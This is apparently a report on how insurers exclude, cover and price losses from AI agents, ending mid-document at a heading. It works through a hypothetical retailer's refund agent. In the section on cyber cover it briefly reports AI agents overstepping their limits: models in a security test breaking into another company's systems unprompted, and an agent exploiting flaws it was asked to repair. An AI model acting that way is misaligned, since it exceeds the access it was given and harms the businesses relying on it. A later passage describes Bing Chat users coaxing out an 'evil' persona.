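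*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that in July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expected rapid adoption of some version in most lines of insurance. She also said insurers might hesitate because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to customers who use it everywhere, and a rival could cover the risk for an extra premium.

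A founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Testudo would gain customers if they did, and there is no good evidence that they have. But some insurers have certainly begun to use them. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. In October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

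The retailer can check the list of endorsements on its policy before it renews. If the list includes CG 40 47, the retailer could ask for CG 40 48 instead, which would keep its cover for fires and injuries.

### When there is no hacker

Fenwick calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, since many insurers treat AI as another way of committing familiar crimes. If a criminal uses AI to break into a retailer's order system, the policy should cover the break-in as it would any other.

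Agents complicate this approach because they can do damage with access that the company gave them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws itself, moves through the company's systems and exposes confidential data. This looks like a cyberattack, but there was no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

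In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having told them to. Hugging Face could report an outside intruder to its insurer, but a retailer whose own agent deletes a week of orders while tidying up records might not be able to. The retailer's claim can then depend on how the policy defines a term. CSIS passes on advice from security executives to check how cyber and tech E&O policies define "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors could leave out an agent.

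Most cyber insurers have responded by clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal. QBE, for example, says its cyber policy will still cover the losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That helps with the first half of the problem, but the deleted orders may not be a conventional cyber incident.

Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, including for failures of a model that many policyholders share. Another possible exclusion would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may class as a non-cyber event. The refund agent's mistakes would often fit that description. In general liability, Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions for agentic AI. CSIS says in one place that Verisk is drafting them and in another that it is weighing them, so they may never reach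 the market.

### Policies written for AI

*Affirmative cover* is protection that a policy explicitly provides. Several insurers now sell it for AI, as a separate policy or as an addition to an existing one. The products differ mainly in their *trigger*, the event that makes the insurer pay.

| Product | Trigger | Intended buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | An AI system performs below an agreed level | AI suppliers that guarantee performance to customers |
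| Armilla | Claims over underperformance, false output or breaches of regulation | Companies that sell or use AI |
| Testudo | A legal claim over generative AI, made during the policy period | Medium and large companies using suppliers' AI |
| AIUC | Failures of an AI agent, such as hallucinations and data leaks | Companies with agents certified to AIUC-1 |
| AXA XL endorsement | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Companies with their own generative AI models |
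| CFC | AI losses named in its existing types of policy | CFC's ordinary business customers |
| PICC, China | Claims that AI content infringed copyright, someone's likeness or reputation | Companies that produce content with AI |

Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. The supplier and the insurer agree on a measure, such as an error rate, and the insurer pays if the AI does worse than agreed. For example, if the software company guaranteed the retailer no more than one mistaken refund in 5,000 conversations, Munich Re could reimburse the $80,000 a year that the company would owe for the excess mistakes. Nobody has to sue or prove carelessness. But the parties have to agree on how to count mistakes, and wrongful refusals would probably go uncounted unless the agreement included them.

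A liability policy like Testudo's, by contrast, pays only if somebody makes a claim against the retailer. Big "I" says Testudo insures customer service chatbots, for example, and that covered losses include financial losses to others from AI errors. That fits the losses of shoppers who relied on the invented returns policy, at least if the retailer legally owes them money. Like other liability policies, it does not cover the mistaken refunds. Testudo's policy is also *claims-made*, meaning it covers claims made while it is in force. If the retailer cancels it in December and a shopper sues in February over advice given in November, the retailer will normally be uninsured.

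The product that best fits the house fire is AI liability insurance from HSB, a Munich Re company. HSB launched it for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. It covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which are almost exactly the losses that CG 40 47 excludes. According to AI Central, one of HSB's examples is water damage caused by a chatbot-written guide to installing an appliance. A small retailer that lost this cover in January could therefore buy it back in March for an additional premium.

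Some products would not cover the retailer. AXA XL's endorsement, introduced in October 2024, excludes companies that only use another firm's AI service. CSIS explains that an insurer can check a model more easily when the customer controls it, and says that most of the specialist market does not cover users of other companies' models, including most small businesses. Testudo and HSB are important exceptions, so a shop with a bought-in chatbot has only a few options.

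In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines, which suits customers who would not think to look for an AI policy. PICC, a state-controlled insurer, is piloting its product in China, where four government bodies have told the industry to develop insurance for AI and other priority technologies. Chinese technology insurance premiums reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, but that figure covers much more than AI.

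Armilla insures a company for up to $25 million and AIUC for up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports that limits on separate AI policies range from $2 million to $50 million. Even $2 million is more than three times the $600,000 boots loss, so for an ordinary retailer the trigger and the exclusions matter more than the limit. The limit is a more serious problem for a company facing a claim like the one from Wolf River Electric, a solar business seeking more than $110 million from Google over false statements in an AI search summary.

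Buyers should also check what kind of insurer issues the policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that several of these products are *surplus lines* policies, which insurers sell without the usual state approval of policy wording and prices. If such an insurer fails, the state fund that protects ordinary policyholders will usually not pay.

### Two maps of what insurers cover

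Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 threats, such as hallucination and data poisoning, with 26 insurance products. Fourteen were affirmative AI products, six were existing types of policy, and six were exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently judged every combination from public documents, using language models to help find sources, and then discussed their disagreements.

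| Position | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The affirmative count does not show that insurers cover more than half of AI risk. The researchers call it an upper bound because they counted a threat as covered if it appeared on a product's web page, even though the contract might contain conditions missing from the page. They also had no data on paid claims, since there are no published loss records for any of the affirmative products.

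The count also gives every product equal weight. A new policy with a handful of customers counts as much as the ISO exclusions, although PYMNTS cites an estimate that about 82% of American property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms. Leung and colleagues also assumed that the ISO exclusions apply to only three of the 55 threats, while Berkley's exclusion applies to 39. If the ISO exclusions also applied to 39, the affirmative share of positions would drop from 52.7% to about 49%.

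Eight products expressly cover hallucination, which helps the retailer. None covers *shadow AI*, employees' use of AI tools without the company's approval. No product expressly covers or excludes an agent that combines private data, untrusted input and outside communication, which is close to the combination that Meta's rule of two restricts. Leung and colleagues sensibly argue that a company should redesign such an agent before looking for insurance.

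Their follow-up study compared the map with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents and found little connection between how often a threat occurs and how many products cover it. Seven products covered *model drift*, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift is probably more common than the records suggest, because a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news. Still, insurers seem to have started with the risks they can define most clearly.

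The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a more pessimistic assessment in October 2025, adapted from work by the broker Aon. Its table, as reproduced by CSIS, lists coverage for 14 AI risks under eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, coverage is available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90, or about 80%.

The 80% figure is weak evidence that insurers are retreating, which is how CSIS presents it. Employment insurance, for example, has never covered patent disputes, so that combination would have counted as an exclusion before any retreat. If each of the 14 risks had exactly one policy that covered it fully, the table would still show 98 exclusions out of 112, or 88%, but a company with all eight policies would have no gap. The number of risks that none of the policies cover matters more. CSIS says there are some, and that others require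 specialist policies that many companies lack, such as crime insurance for stolen money.

Much of the difference between the two maps comes from how they treat combinations with no public position. If Leung and colleagues had counted these as excluded, their excluded share would have been 74%, close to the Geneva Association's 80%. The Geneva table also leaves out the new AI policies and appeared before the ISO exclusions took effect.

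### Are insurers retreating?

CSIS argues that many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing anything they cannot insure, and that in the worst case a lack of insurance could halt the spread of AI. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they point out that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber risks.

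The evidence indicates that insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks in some kinds of insurance but not in all. General liability insurers have obtained permission to exclude these risks, and Fenwick finds the most significant recent changes in directors and officers (D&O) and employment policies, where several insurers have introduced absolute exclusions. Cyber insurers mostly continue to cover AI risks. Specialists such as Armilla, Testudo and HSB are entering the market, and CSIS accepts that new cover from CFC, Coalition and AIUC gives Abraham and Sharkey's argument some support.

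CSIS's comparison with a legal ban seems too strong for the retailer. Companies routinely take uninsured risks, and the retailer could keep using its agent by lowering the refund cap and accepting the remaining losses. The comparison fits the software company better. Large customers often refuse suppliers that cannot prove they are insured, so the company could lose contracts because of an exclusion in its tech E&O policy, even if its agent never makes a serious mistake.

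Abraham and Sharkey's expectation may be right for the market as a whole but still not help a small shop much. Replacement policies exist, but a shop has to know that it needs one, and it can easily miss an exclusion added at renewal. CSIS recommends a deadline for insurers to declare, for each type of policy, whether they cover AI, exclude it or leave the policy silent on it. It admits that this would probably produce some new exclusions, because insurers forced to choose may exclude AI. But a shop that knows it has no cover can buy some or change how it uses the agent before a loss occurs.

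It should soon be possible to collect better evidence. Most business policies last a year, so by early 2027 nearly all of them will have come up for renewal since the ISO forms took effect. No institution now has a national map of the gaps in coverage, and CSIS wants state commissioners to build one from the exclusions they have approved. The map would be cheap to build, but it would show only what insurers are allowed to exclude. To find out what insurers have actually excluded, the commissioners would need to examine a sample of the policies that businesses hold.

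## How insurers price AI risk

A shop that finds an AI exclusion in its renewal papers can ask another insurer for a quote. That insurer needs a price high enough to pay future claims and low enough for the shop to accept. It would base a fire insurance price on decades of claims, but it has very few claims involving AI agents, so it has to rely on theory, test results and a good deal of judgement.

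### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers often assess a new risk using the nine criteria in Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks, nobody can tell chance failures from built-in ones |
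| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | A failure can spread widely or last a long time |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Similar losses happen often enough to estimate a rate | There is little history, and uses vary greatly |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify safeguards |
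| Premium | The price covers losses and costs but stays affordable | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most |
| Coverage limits | The policy pays enough to satisfy customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legality | The law is clear enough to define the cover | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

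The Geneva Association's summary identifies three of these as the main problems: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS relies on the same assessment but lists loss frequency instead of average loss as a failure, and it counts five criteria under strain in one passage and six in another.

The substitution matters because the two problems need different solutions. A shortage of data on frequency should ease as claims accumulate, and the Geneva Association expects enough losses for a reliable estimate in the medium term. But recording losses does not reduce their size, so the incident database that CSIS recommends would help most with a problem that the Geneva Association considers less serious.

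Few insurers have measured the average loss, so it is also hard to be sure that it is large. The Actuary Magazine's *AI Insurability* expects a significant average loss per incident but notes that historical data for modelling it are scarce. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and a basis for discussion.

Generative AI is also too broad a category to call insurable or uninsurable as a whole. The refund agent's everyday mistakes would do well on most of Berliner's criteria because they are frequent, small and limited by the refund cap. The returns policy that the same agent invented and repeated to 5,000 shoppers would do much worse.

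### How one price drives out careful customers

Information asymmetry is the criterion that standards and audits could improve most directly. Suppose an insurer offers cover to equal numbers of careful and careless retailers. A careful retailer loses $20,000 a year on average and a careless one $100,000, but their applications look the same. Ignoring its own costs, the insurer would break even by charging each retailer $60,000 a year.

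A careful retailer would pay somewhat more than its expected loss to be insured, say up to $30,000, so it doesn't buy insurance at $60,000. Only careless retailers remain, and the insurer has to raise the price to $100,000. Half the market is now uninsured, even though every careful retailer would have paid more than the cost of insuring it.

If the insurer could verify which retailers are careful, it could charge them $20,000 and the others $100,000. A $5,000 audit would bring a careful retailer's total to $25,000, still within its limit. A careless retailer would have reason to spend $40,000 a year on better safeguards, because they could reduce its premium by $80,000.

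Certification can still work if the audit passes a few careless retailers, but not many. If one careless retailer in ten obtained a certificate, the break-even price for certified retailers would be about $27,300. If one in five did, it would be about $33,300, and the careful retailers would leave again. To keep them, the audit could pass at most one careless retailer in seven, or one in fifteen if each retailer also has to pay $5,000 for the audit. A lenient verifier could therefore drive careful companies out of the insurance market as well as mislead their customers.

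There is some evidence of adverse selection in AI insurance, but it is inconclusive. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 business insurance customers in six countries and found more demand for cover among those that used generative AI often or had experienced severe failures. Adverse selection depends on what the insurer cannot find out, and an insurer can ask how often a company uses AI. A company that has had a severe failure may also have improved its safeguards since.

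Insurers may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered their policyholders' management of AI risk adequate. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing AI agents. The surveys asked different questions, and underwriters may have turned away the worst applicants, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

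### What the loss records contain

Even for a retailer with an excellent audit, the insurer needs to know how often losses occur and what they cost. Insurers' own claims should be the best source. In a November press release, published as LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), the insurer Allianz Commercial said that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data. It was tracking some claims worth millions of euros over allegedly defective vehicle safety systems and misleading statements to investors about AI. It thought these cases could cost the industry around $100 million in total.

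Allianz believes the confirmed losses are only a small part of the real total. Like any insurer, Allianz has an interest in customers worrying about risk, but its reasons are plausible. Hinton (2026) explains in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that insurers record many AI losses as cyber, directors' liability or product liability claims, and most are not yet equipped to track AI's part in them. Employees also use AI tools without telling anyone. If a clerk copies a wrong price from a chatbot into a quotation, the insurer will probably record a clerical error.

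Public records contain more cases, but few resemble the retailer's. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright disputes were the most common cases, and companies that deploy AI rarely appeared.

The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm, logged 346 incidents in 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes, according to TechRound (2026). Stanford University's AI Index, using the same database, counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Analysts at Verisk, the company behind the standard exclusions, judged that about 77% of incidents reported in 2025 potentially had some insurance impact (Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026)). This figure does not measure how many victims had a policy or made a claim.

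Lawsuits are closer to what a liability insurer pays for. Gallagher Re, working with MIT and Testudo, counted more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), lawsuits grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. Annual growth rose from 59% in 2023–24 to 137% in 2024–25. Patent claims made up 11.9% of cases and copyright claims 11.2%.

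Trout and colleagues give a different figure, about 800 lawsuits in 2025 alone, up 140% from 2024. The similar growth rates suggest that the two counts share a source, and someone may have mistaken a running total for a single year's figure. If 700 is the running total, 2025 accounts for roughly 400 cases. An insurer that used the wrong number would misjudge the number of lawsuits in 2025 by about a factor of two.

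Information on the cost of a lawsuit is even scarcer. Reuters (2025), again using Testudo's data, reported a median award of $4 million in settled AI cases. The median is a poor guide to the average when a few cases are enormous. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which EconoFact describes as the largest in history, equals 375 awards of $4 million. Neither the median nor that settlement helps much in estimating the cost of a small claim, such as one over a $110 pair of boots.

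An insurer also can't estimate its losses by multiplying the number of incidents by a typical award, because the harms people report differ from those they take to court. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared AI cases in US federal court opinions with the incident database. Intellectual property accounted for 29% of the opinions, but the closest incident category made up 0.2% of incidents. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15% of incidents, while similar topics appeared in less than 5% of opinions. Part of the difference arises because the two sources' categories don't match.

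### Why a count is not a rate

To calculate a failure rate, an insurer needs usage figures as well as a complete count of incidents. The count also depends on how hard people look. In its report for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) described concentrated searches of news from Southeastern Europe for incidents it had missed. In the next three months, it added about 148 entries, numbered 1471 to 1618. Wider searches make the database more useful, but they make its growth a poor measure of whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

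Trout and colleagues tried to solve this by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage. Their data included incident databases, lawsuits, developers' safety disclosures, daily message counts, business spending on AI and the volume of text that models process. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. Over two years, incidents therefore quadrupled while usage grew about twentyfold:

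2<sup>2</sup> ÷ 4.5<sup>2</sup> = 4 ÷ 20.25 ≈ 0.20

An analysis by AIUC, which benefits if AI agents look insurable, found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The result held up when the researchers removed one or two data series at a time, but they consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

The usage index may exaggerate the improvement, because an agent that reasons longer before paying a refund processes more text without serving more shoppers. If many agents did this, incidents per shopper fell by less than 80%.

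The ratio also counts a wrong answer and a death as one incident each. An insurer's expected loss is the number of incidents multiplied by their average cost, so if the rate fell by 80% but the average incident became five times as expensive, the expected loss would stay the same. Trout and colleagues believe that the worst losses are growing, from Air Canada's invented refund policy to wrongful-death lawsuits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

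Still, the attempt supports basing premiums on use. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes insurers that price ordinary technology policies by revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims. If the retailer expanded its agent from a trial of 100,000 conversations a year to two million, its revenue and staff might hardly change, but the agent would have twenty times as many chances to make a mistake.

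Using claim rates from cyber insurance to price AI risk would be a mistake, even though cyber insurance has better records. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents into types of loss that an AI agent could also cause, and all but one fitted. It did not infer from this that agents would fail as often as other software. Its pricing model varies the assumed frequency of claims to see how much the results change.

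### A premium for the refund agent

Trout and colleagues propose using test results to supplement the missing claims history. Their method starts from the expected loss, adjusts it for the system and its industry, and adds a loading for *accumulation risk*, the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. With a profit margin, the calculation is:

premium = (*f* × *n* × *c* × *S* × *I* × *A*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

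The table gives invented values for the refund agent. In this example, the software company has reduced the agent's failure rate from one in 1,000 conversations to one in 5,000, and the policy pays for every failure.

| Term | Meaning | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | Failures per conversation in tests | 20 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0002 |
| *n* | Conversations per year | 2,000,000 |
| *c* | Average insured cost of a failure | $150 |
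| *S* | Adjustment for the system and its safeguards | 0.9 |
| *I* | Adjustment for the industry | 1.2 |
| *A* | Loading for accumulation risk | 1.3 |
| *m* | Insurer's margin, as a share of the premium | 10% |

The insurer expects 400 failures a year at $150 each, for a total of $60,000. The three adjustments raise this by about 40% to $84,240. The insurer then divides by 0.9 to leave a margin of 10%, so the retailer pays $93,600.

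The $150 cost is higher than the average mistaken refund of $50 because it includes staff time and compensation for shoppers whom the agent wrongly denied refunds. The system adjustment is below 1 because the retailer keeps good logs and can quickly return to an earlier version. The insurer should not lower the adjustment further for the $100 refund cap if the cap was working during the tests, because the failure rate already reflects it.

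The industry adjustment is above 1 because an online shop deals with many strangers, some of whom will try to get refunds they are not owed. The insurer adds the accumulation loading because thousands of other policyholders may use an agent built on the same model. All three numbers together add $24,240 to the expected loss, and an insurer would have to choose them largely by judgement because it has too few claims to calculate them.

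### How far the price could move

The $93,600 price is imprecise because it is based on 20 failures in 100,000 test conversations, and another 100,000 conversations with the same agent would probably produce a different number of failures. The 95% confidence interval around 20 runs from about 12 to 31, which corresponds to premiums from about $57,000 to $145,000.

More testing would narrow the range, but slowly. If the testers ran four times as many conversations, 400,000 in all, and found 80 failures, the range would be about half as wide, from about $74,000 to $117,000.

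Extra tests would not correct a wrong estimate of the average cost of a failure. If one failure in 400 led to a lawsuit and cost $20,000, that average would rise from $150 to about $200 and the premium to about $125,000, even though the agent failed no more often.

The formula also omits what the insurer pays brokers, underwriters, claims staff and possibly the testers. If these expenses took 30% of the premium, a fairly ordinary share in commercial insurance, the retailer would pay $140,400 for protection against an average loss of $60,000.

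At that price, the retailer should probably not insure its everyday failures. If failures are independent, it will usually have 360 to 440 a year, costing $54,000 to $66,000, which a business can plan for. Other companies seem to reason similarly, since the Geneva Association found that frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand for insurance.

The retailer has more need of insurance against the $600,000 loss from the invented returns policy. It could accept a *deductible* of $100,000 a year, meaning it would bear the first $100,000 of losses before the insurer paid anything. In a normal year, the insurer would pay nothing. In a year with the large failure, losses would total about $660,000 and the insurer would pay about $560,000.

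| Annual chance of the large failure | Insurer's expected payment |
|---|---|
| 1% | $5,600 |
| 5% | $28,000 |
| 10% | $56,000 |

The price now depends almost entirely on a probability that ordinary tests can't measure. The failure came from a faulty model update, so 100,000 conversations with the previous version would not have revealed it. Test-based pricing therefore works best for common losses, which companies have the least need to insure. For rarer losses, the insurer would learn more by asking how the software company checks updates before releasing them.

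### Can tests replace claims history?

Companies that sell AI insurance have a reasonable argument for relying on tests, since old claims can be a poor guide to new agents. Armilla points out that claims history is backward-looking, and the company combines technical evaluations with trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts.

Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers who wrote the article in Insurance Thought Leadership, is more sceptical. To set a price, an underwriter needs a test result that predicts how often losses occur, how much they cost and how they add up across many customers. Proeve has not seen anyone publicly demonstrate a test that does this. Gallagher Re concluded in a June 2026 report that current evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

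How useful a model's error rate is for pricing depends on what the policy covers. Munich Re uses the error rate to price its performance insurance, according to the Geneva Association. That makes sense because the error rate measures nearly the same thing as the insured event. A liability claim requires more than an error. For example, a shopper has to believe an AI agent's false answer, lose money because of it, complain and have a legal right to compensation. Two agents with the same error rate could therefore produce very different numbers of claims.

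Proeve also objects that some insurers, including Armilla and AIUC, evaluate the systems they cover, so their results are not independent. This is a problem for a retailer that uses the results to choose an agent, but less of one for the insurer's own pricing, because an insurer that overrates its customers' agents will have to pay the claims. A company that earns money from both certificates and insurance still has conflicting incentives when it evaluates an agent.

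Self-reported answers are also unreliable. Cyber insurers used to ask applicants whether they had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. According to Proeve, about half of those who answered yes had not set it up properly. Insurers began to check more carefully only after the wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

An AI insurer would find checking harder. Firms can scan a company's internet connections from outside and give it a security score, but such a scan cannot show how large a refund the agent may approve. The retailer may not want to share internal data, for fear that the insurer will use it to dispute a claim. The insurer may not want access either, because the customer could sue it if it discovers a weakness and does nothing.

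Human approval is just as hard to price. The broker Lockton warns that underwriting and pricing may have to change as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). An insurer might charge the retailer less because an employee approves large refunds, without knowing whether the employee reads the requests.

Trout and colleagues consider nuclear power an encouraging precedent because, they say, its insurers were pricing risk with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite very limited data. But a nuclear reactor runs for decades with much the same design, which gives engineers time to study it. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents and about 50 years for nuclear plants. AI insurers will see mistakes sooner, but may have little time to use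 what they learn before the next model is released.

Insurers could settle much of the argument by checking whether test results predict claims. Suppose 5% of customers with poor results make a claim each year, compared with 2.5% of those with good results. An insurer would need about 900 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Probably no AI insurer has that many, since Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability insurance "immaterial". Several insurers could reach that number by pooling their records if they used the same tests.

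### Discounts for good safeguards

Insurers in other industries have reduced premiums for customers with good controls. For example, anaesthetists who followed recommended practices received discounts of 15–25%. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits training and inspects plants. Nuclear Energy Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, supported this work. Trout and colleagues report that operators received premium discounts for good performance, but they give no figure.

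Cyber insurers are less consistent. Some offer premium credits for particular security services, while many refuse to cover applicants that lack basic controls. Such a requirement works well for safeguards that every customer should have, but it gives companies no reason to do more than the minimum. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop a reliable way to verify customers' controls.

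The size of an insurer's discount determines which safeguards are worth buying for an insured company. Suppose a new check would cost the retailer $25,000 a year and halve the refund agent's failures. The check is worth having because it would prevent $30,000 of expected losses. But if the retailer has full insurance at $93,600 and the insurer offers a 20% discount, the retailer saves only $18,720 and has no financial reason to buy the check. If the insurer instead repeated the tests and applied the formula to the new failure rate, the premium would fall by half, to $46,800, and the retailer would save more than the check costs.

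An insurer will hesitate to offer such a large discount after one good test, because the improvement might be partly luck. But if the retailer has a deductible and pays for its everyday failures itself, it keeps the full $30,000 that the check saves, whatever the insurer thinks of the test.

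## Losses that hit many policyholders at once

With a $100,000 deductible, the retailer pays for its refund agent's everyday mistakes and the insurer pays most of the cost of the rare $600,000 failure. The insurer can absorb such losses if they hit only a few customers each year. But this failure came from a faulty update to a foundation model that thousands of the insurer's other customers may also use.

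### Why pooling works, and when it stops

Suppose the insurer covers 10,000 retailers, each with a 5% chance a year of a failure that costs the insurer $560,000. Its expected cost is $280 million a year. If the failures are independent, between about 457 and 543 retailers will have one in 95% of years, so the insurer will pay between $256 million and $304 million. A modest margin in the premium covers costs above the expected $280 million in those years.

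Now suppose all 10,000 retailers use the same model, and a bad update hits them all. The expected cost is still $280 million a year, but on average the insurer pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $5.6 billion in the other. If it collected $300 million a year and saved all of it, it would need 19 years without a claim to have enough, and a bad year in the first decade would bankrupt it.

Most real cases lie between these two. Statisticians describe the overlap between two policies' losses with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 for independent losses and 1 for losses that always move together. For *n* policies whose annual losses each have a standard deviation of *s*, the variance of the average loss is:

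*s*² × [(1 − *r*) ÷ *n* + *r*]

The formula comes from adding *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r* × *s*², then dividing by *n*². The first term in the brackets shrinks as the insurer adds customers, but the second does not. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss when *s* is $1 million.

| Number of policies | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $244,000 |
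| 10,000 | $10,000 | $224,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $224,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between policies' losses makes the average loss across 10,000 policies about as variable as the average across 20 independent ones. Testers who reword a few scripts a thousand times have the same problem, because their results are correlated and so provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests would.

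The correlation also raises the premium, because an insurer needs capital to survive a bad year and investors expect a return on it. Suppose the insurer holds capital equal to two standard deviations of its total losses and pays investors 10% a year. With 10,000 policies, that return costs $2,000 per policy if losses are independent and about $45,000 if their correlation is 0.05, even though the average loss is the same.

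*Reinsurance*, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, normally helps because insurers often have their bad years at different times. It helps much less if their customers all depend on the same few AI models.

### Where shared failures could come from

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, dominate the market for foundation models. If the 10,000 retailers were spread evenly across three models, each with an independent 5% chance of a bad update, the insurer would face a loss of at least $1.9 billion about one year in seven. That loss is easier to survive than one of $5.6 billion, but most insurers could not absorb it from one product.

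Trout and colleagues describe several other sources of such losses. AWS, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on, so a backup model helps less if it runs in the same cloud. A single appeal court ruling could expand liability for every company with an agent, whichever model it uses. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. A new model can also change everyone's risk even if it has no faults, for instance by making security holes easier to find.

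Agents can also trigger failures in each other. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat coaxed it into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in web searches, which made the persona easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures among interacting agents full time.

None of these shared weaknesses has yet caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues point out that developers replace much of their software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to generate claims than asbestos did. Each provider also runs several families of models that fail in different ways.

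CSIS argues that cyber insurance had an easier start than AI insurance, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. But its paper also cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one security company's faulty update disabled computers at businesses around the world. This undermines the contrast, and AI seems to differ from ordinary software only in degree. Leung and colleagues, however, consider dependence on a few foundation models a new problem, the only new one among three kinds of AI risk that fall outside conventional insurance.

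Insurers can hardly judge how many policyholders a single failure would hit, since nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same model, cloud or tool. Gallagher reports that some insurers and reinsurers are developing ways to monitor their exposure to dominant AI platforms. Insurers could start by asking each customer which model its agent uses. But a retailer that bought its agent from a software company would have to ask that company, and the answer could change the next month.

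### Excluding failures of a shared model

For now, insurers mainly protect themselves with low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from upstream model failures, among which they count hallucinations, outages and defects. This would protect the insurer, but the retailer would lose cover for the faulty update, the loss it has most reason to insure. The exclusion is also broader than necessary, because most hallucinations affect one customer at a time. An exclusion that applied only when the same fault hit many businesses would deal with accumulation risk and leave other losses insured.

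Enforcing either version requires good records. Suppose the agent wrongly promises a shopper 90 days to return her boots, and the insurer blames the foundation model. Besides the usual logs, an investigator needs the documents the agent looked up and the software company's instructions. The investigator can then ask the model the same question with and without this material. If the model answers wrongly 3 times in 100 on its own and 40 times in 100 with the software company's outdated summary of the return policy, the summary is the more likely cause.

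Without logs, nobody can run that comparison, and the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies. A retailer with poor records could therefore find it easier to collect on its policy than one with good records. Insurers can avoid this by making logs a condition of cover. Even then, Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation.

The policy also has to define what counts as a single loss. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. The same question applies to the 5,000 worn-boots refunds. If the deductible were $1,000 per claim, the insurer would owe nothing on 5,000 separate claims of $120, but $599,000 on one claim of $600,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies state in advance whether, for example, similar hallucinations from one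 bad dataset count as a single loss.

### What the leading AI companies can buy

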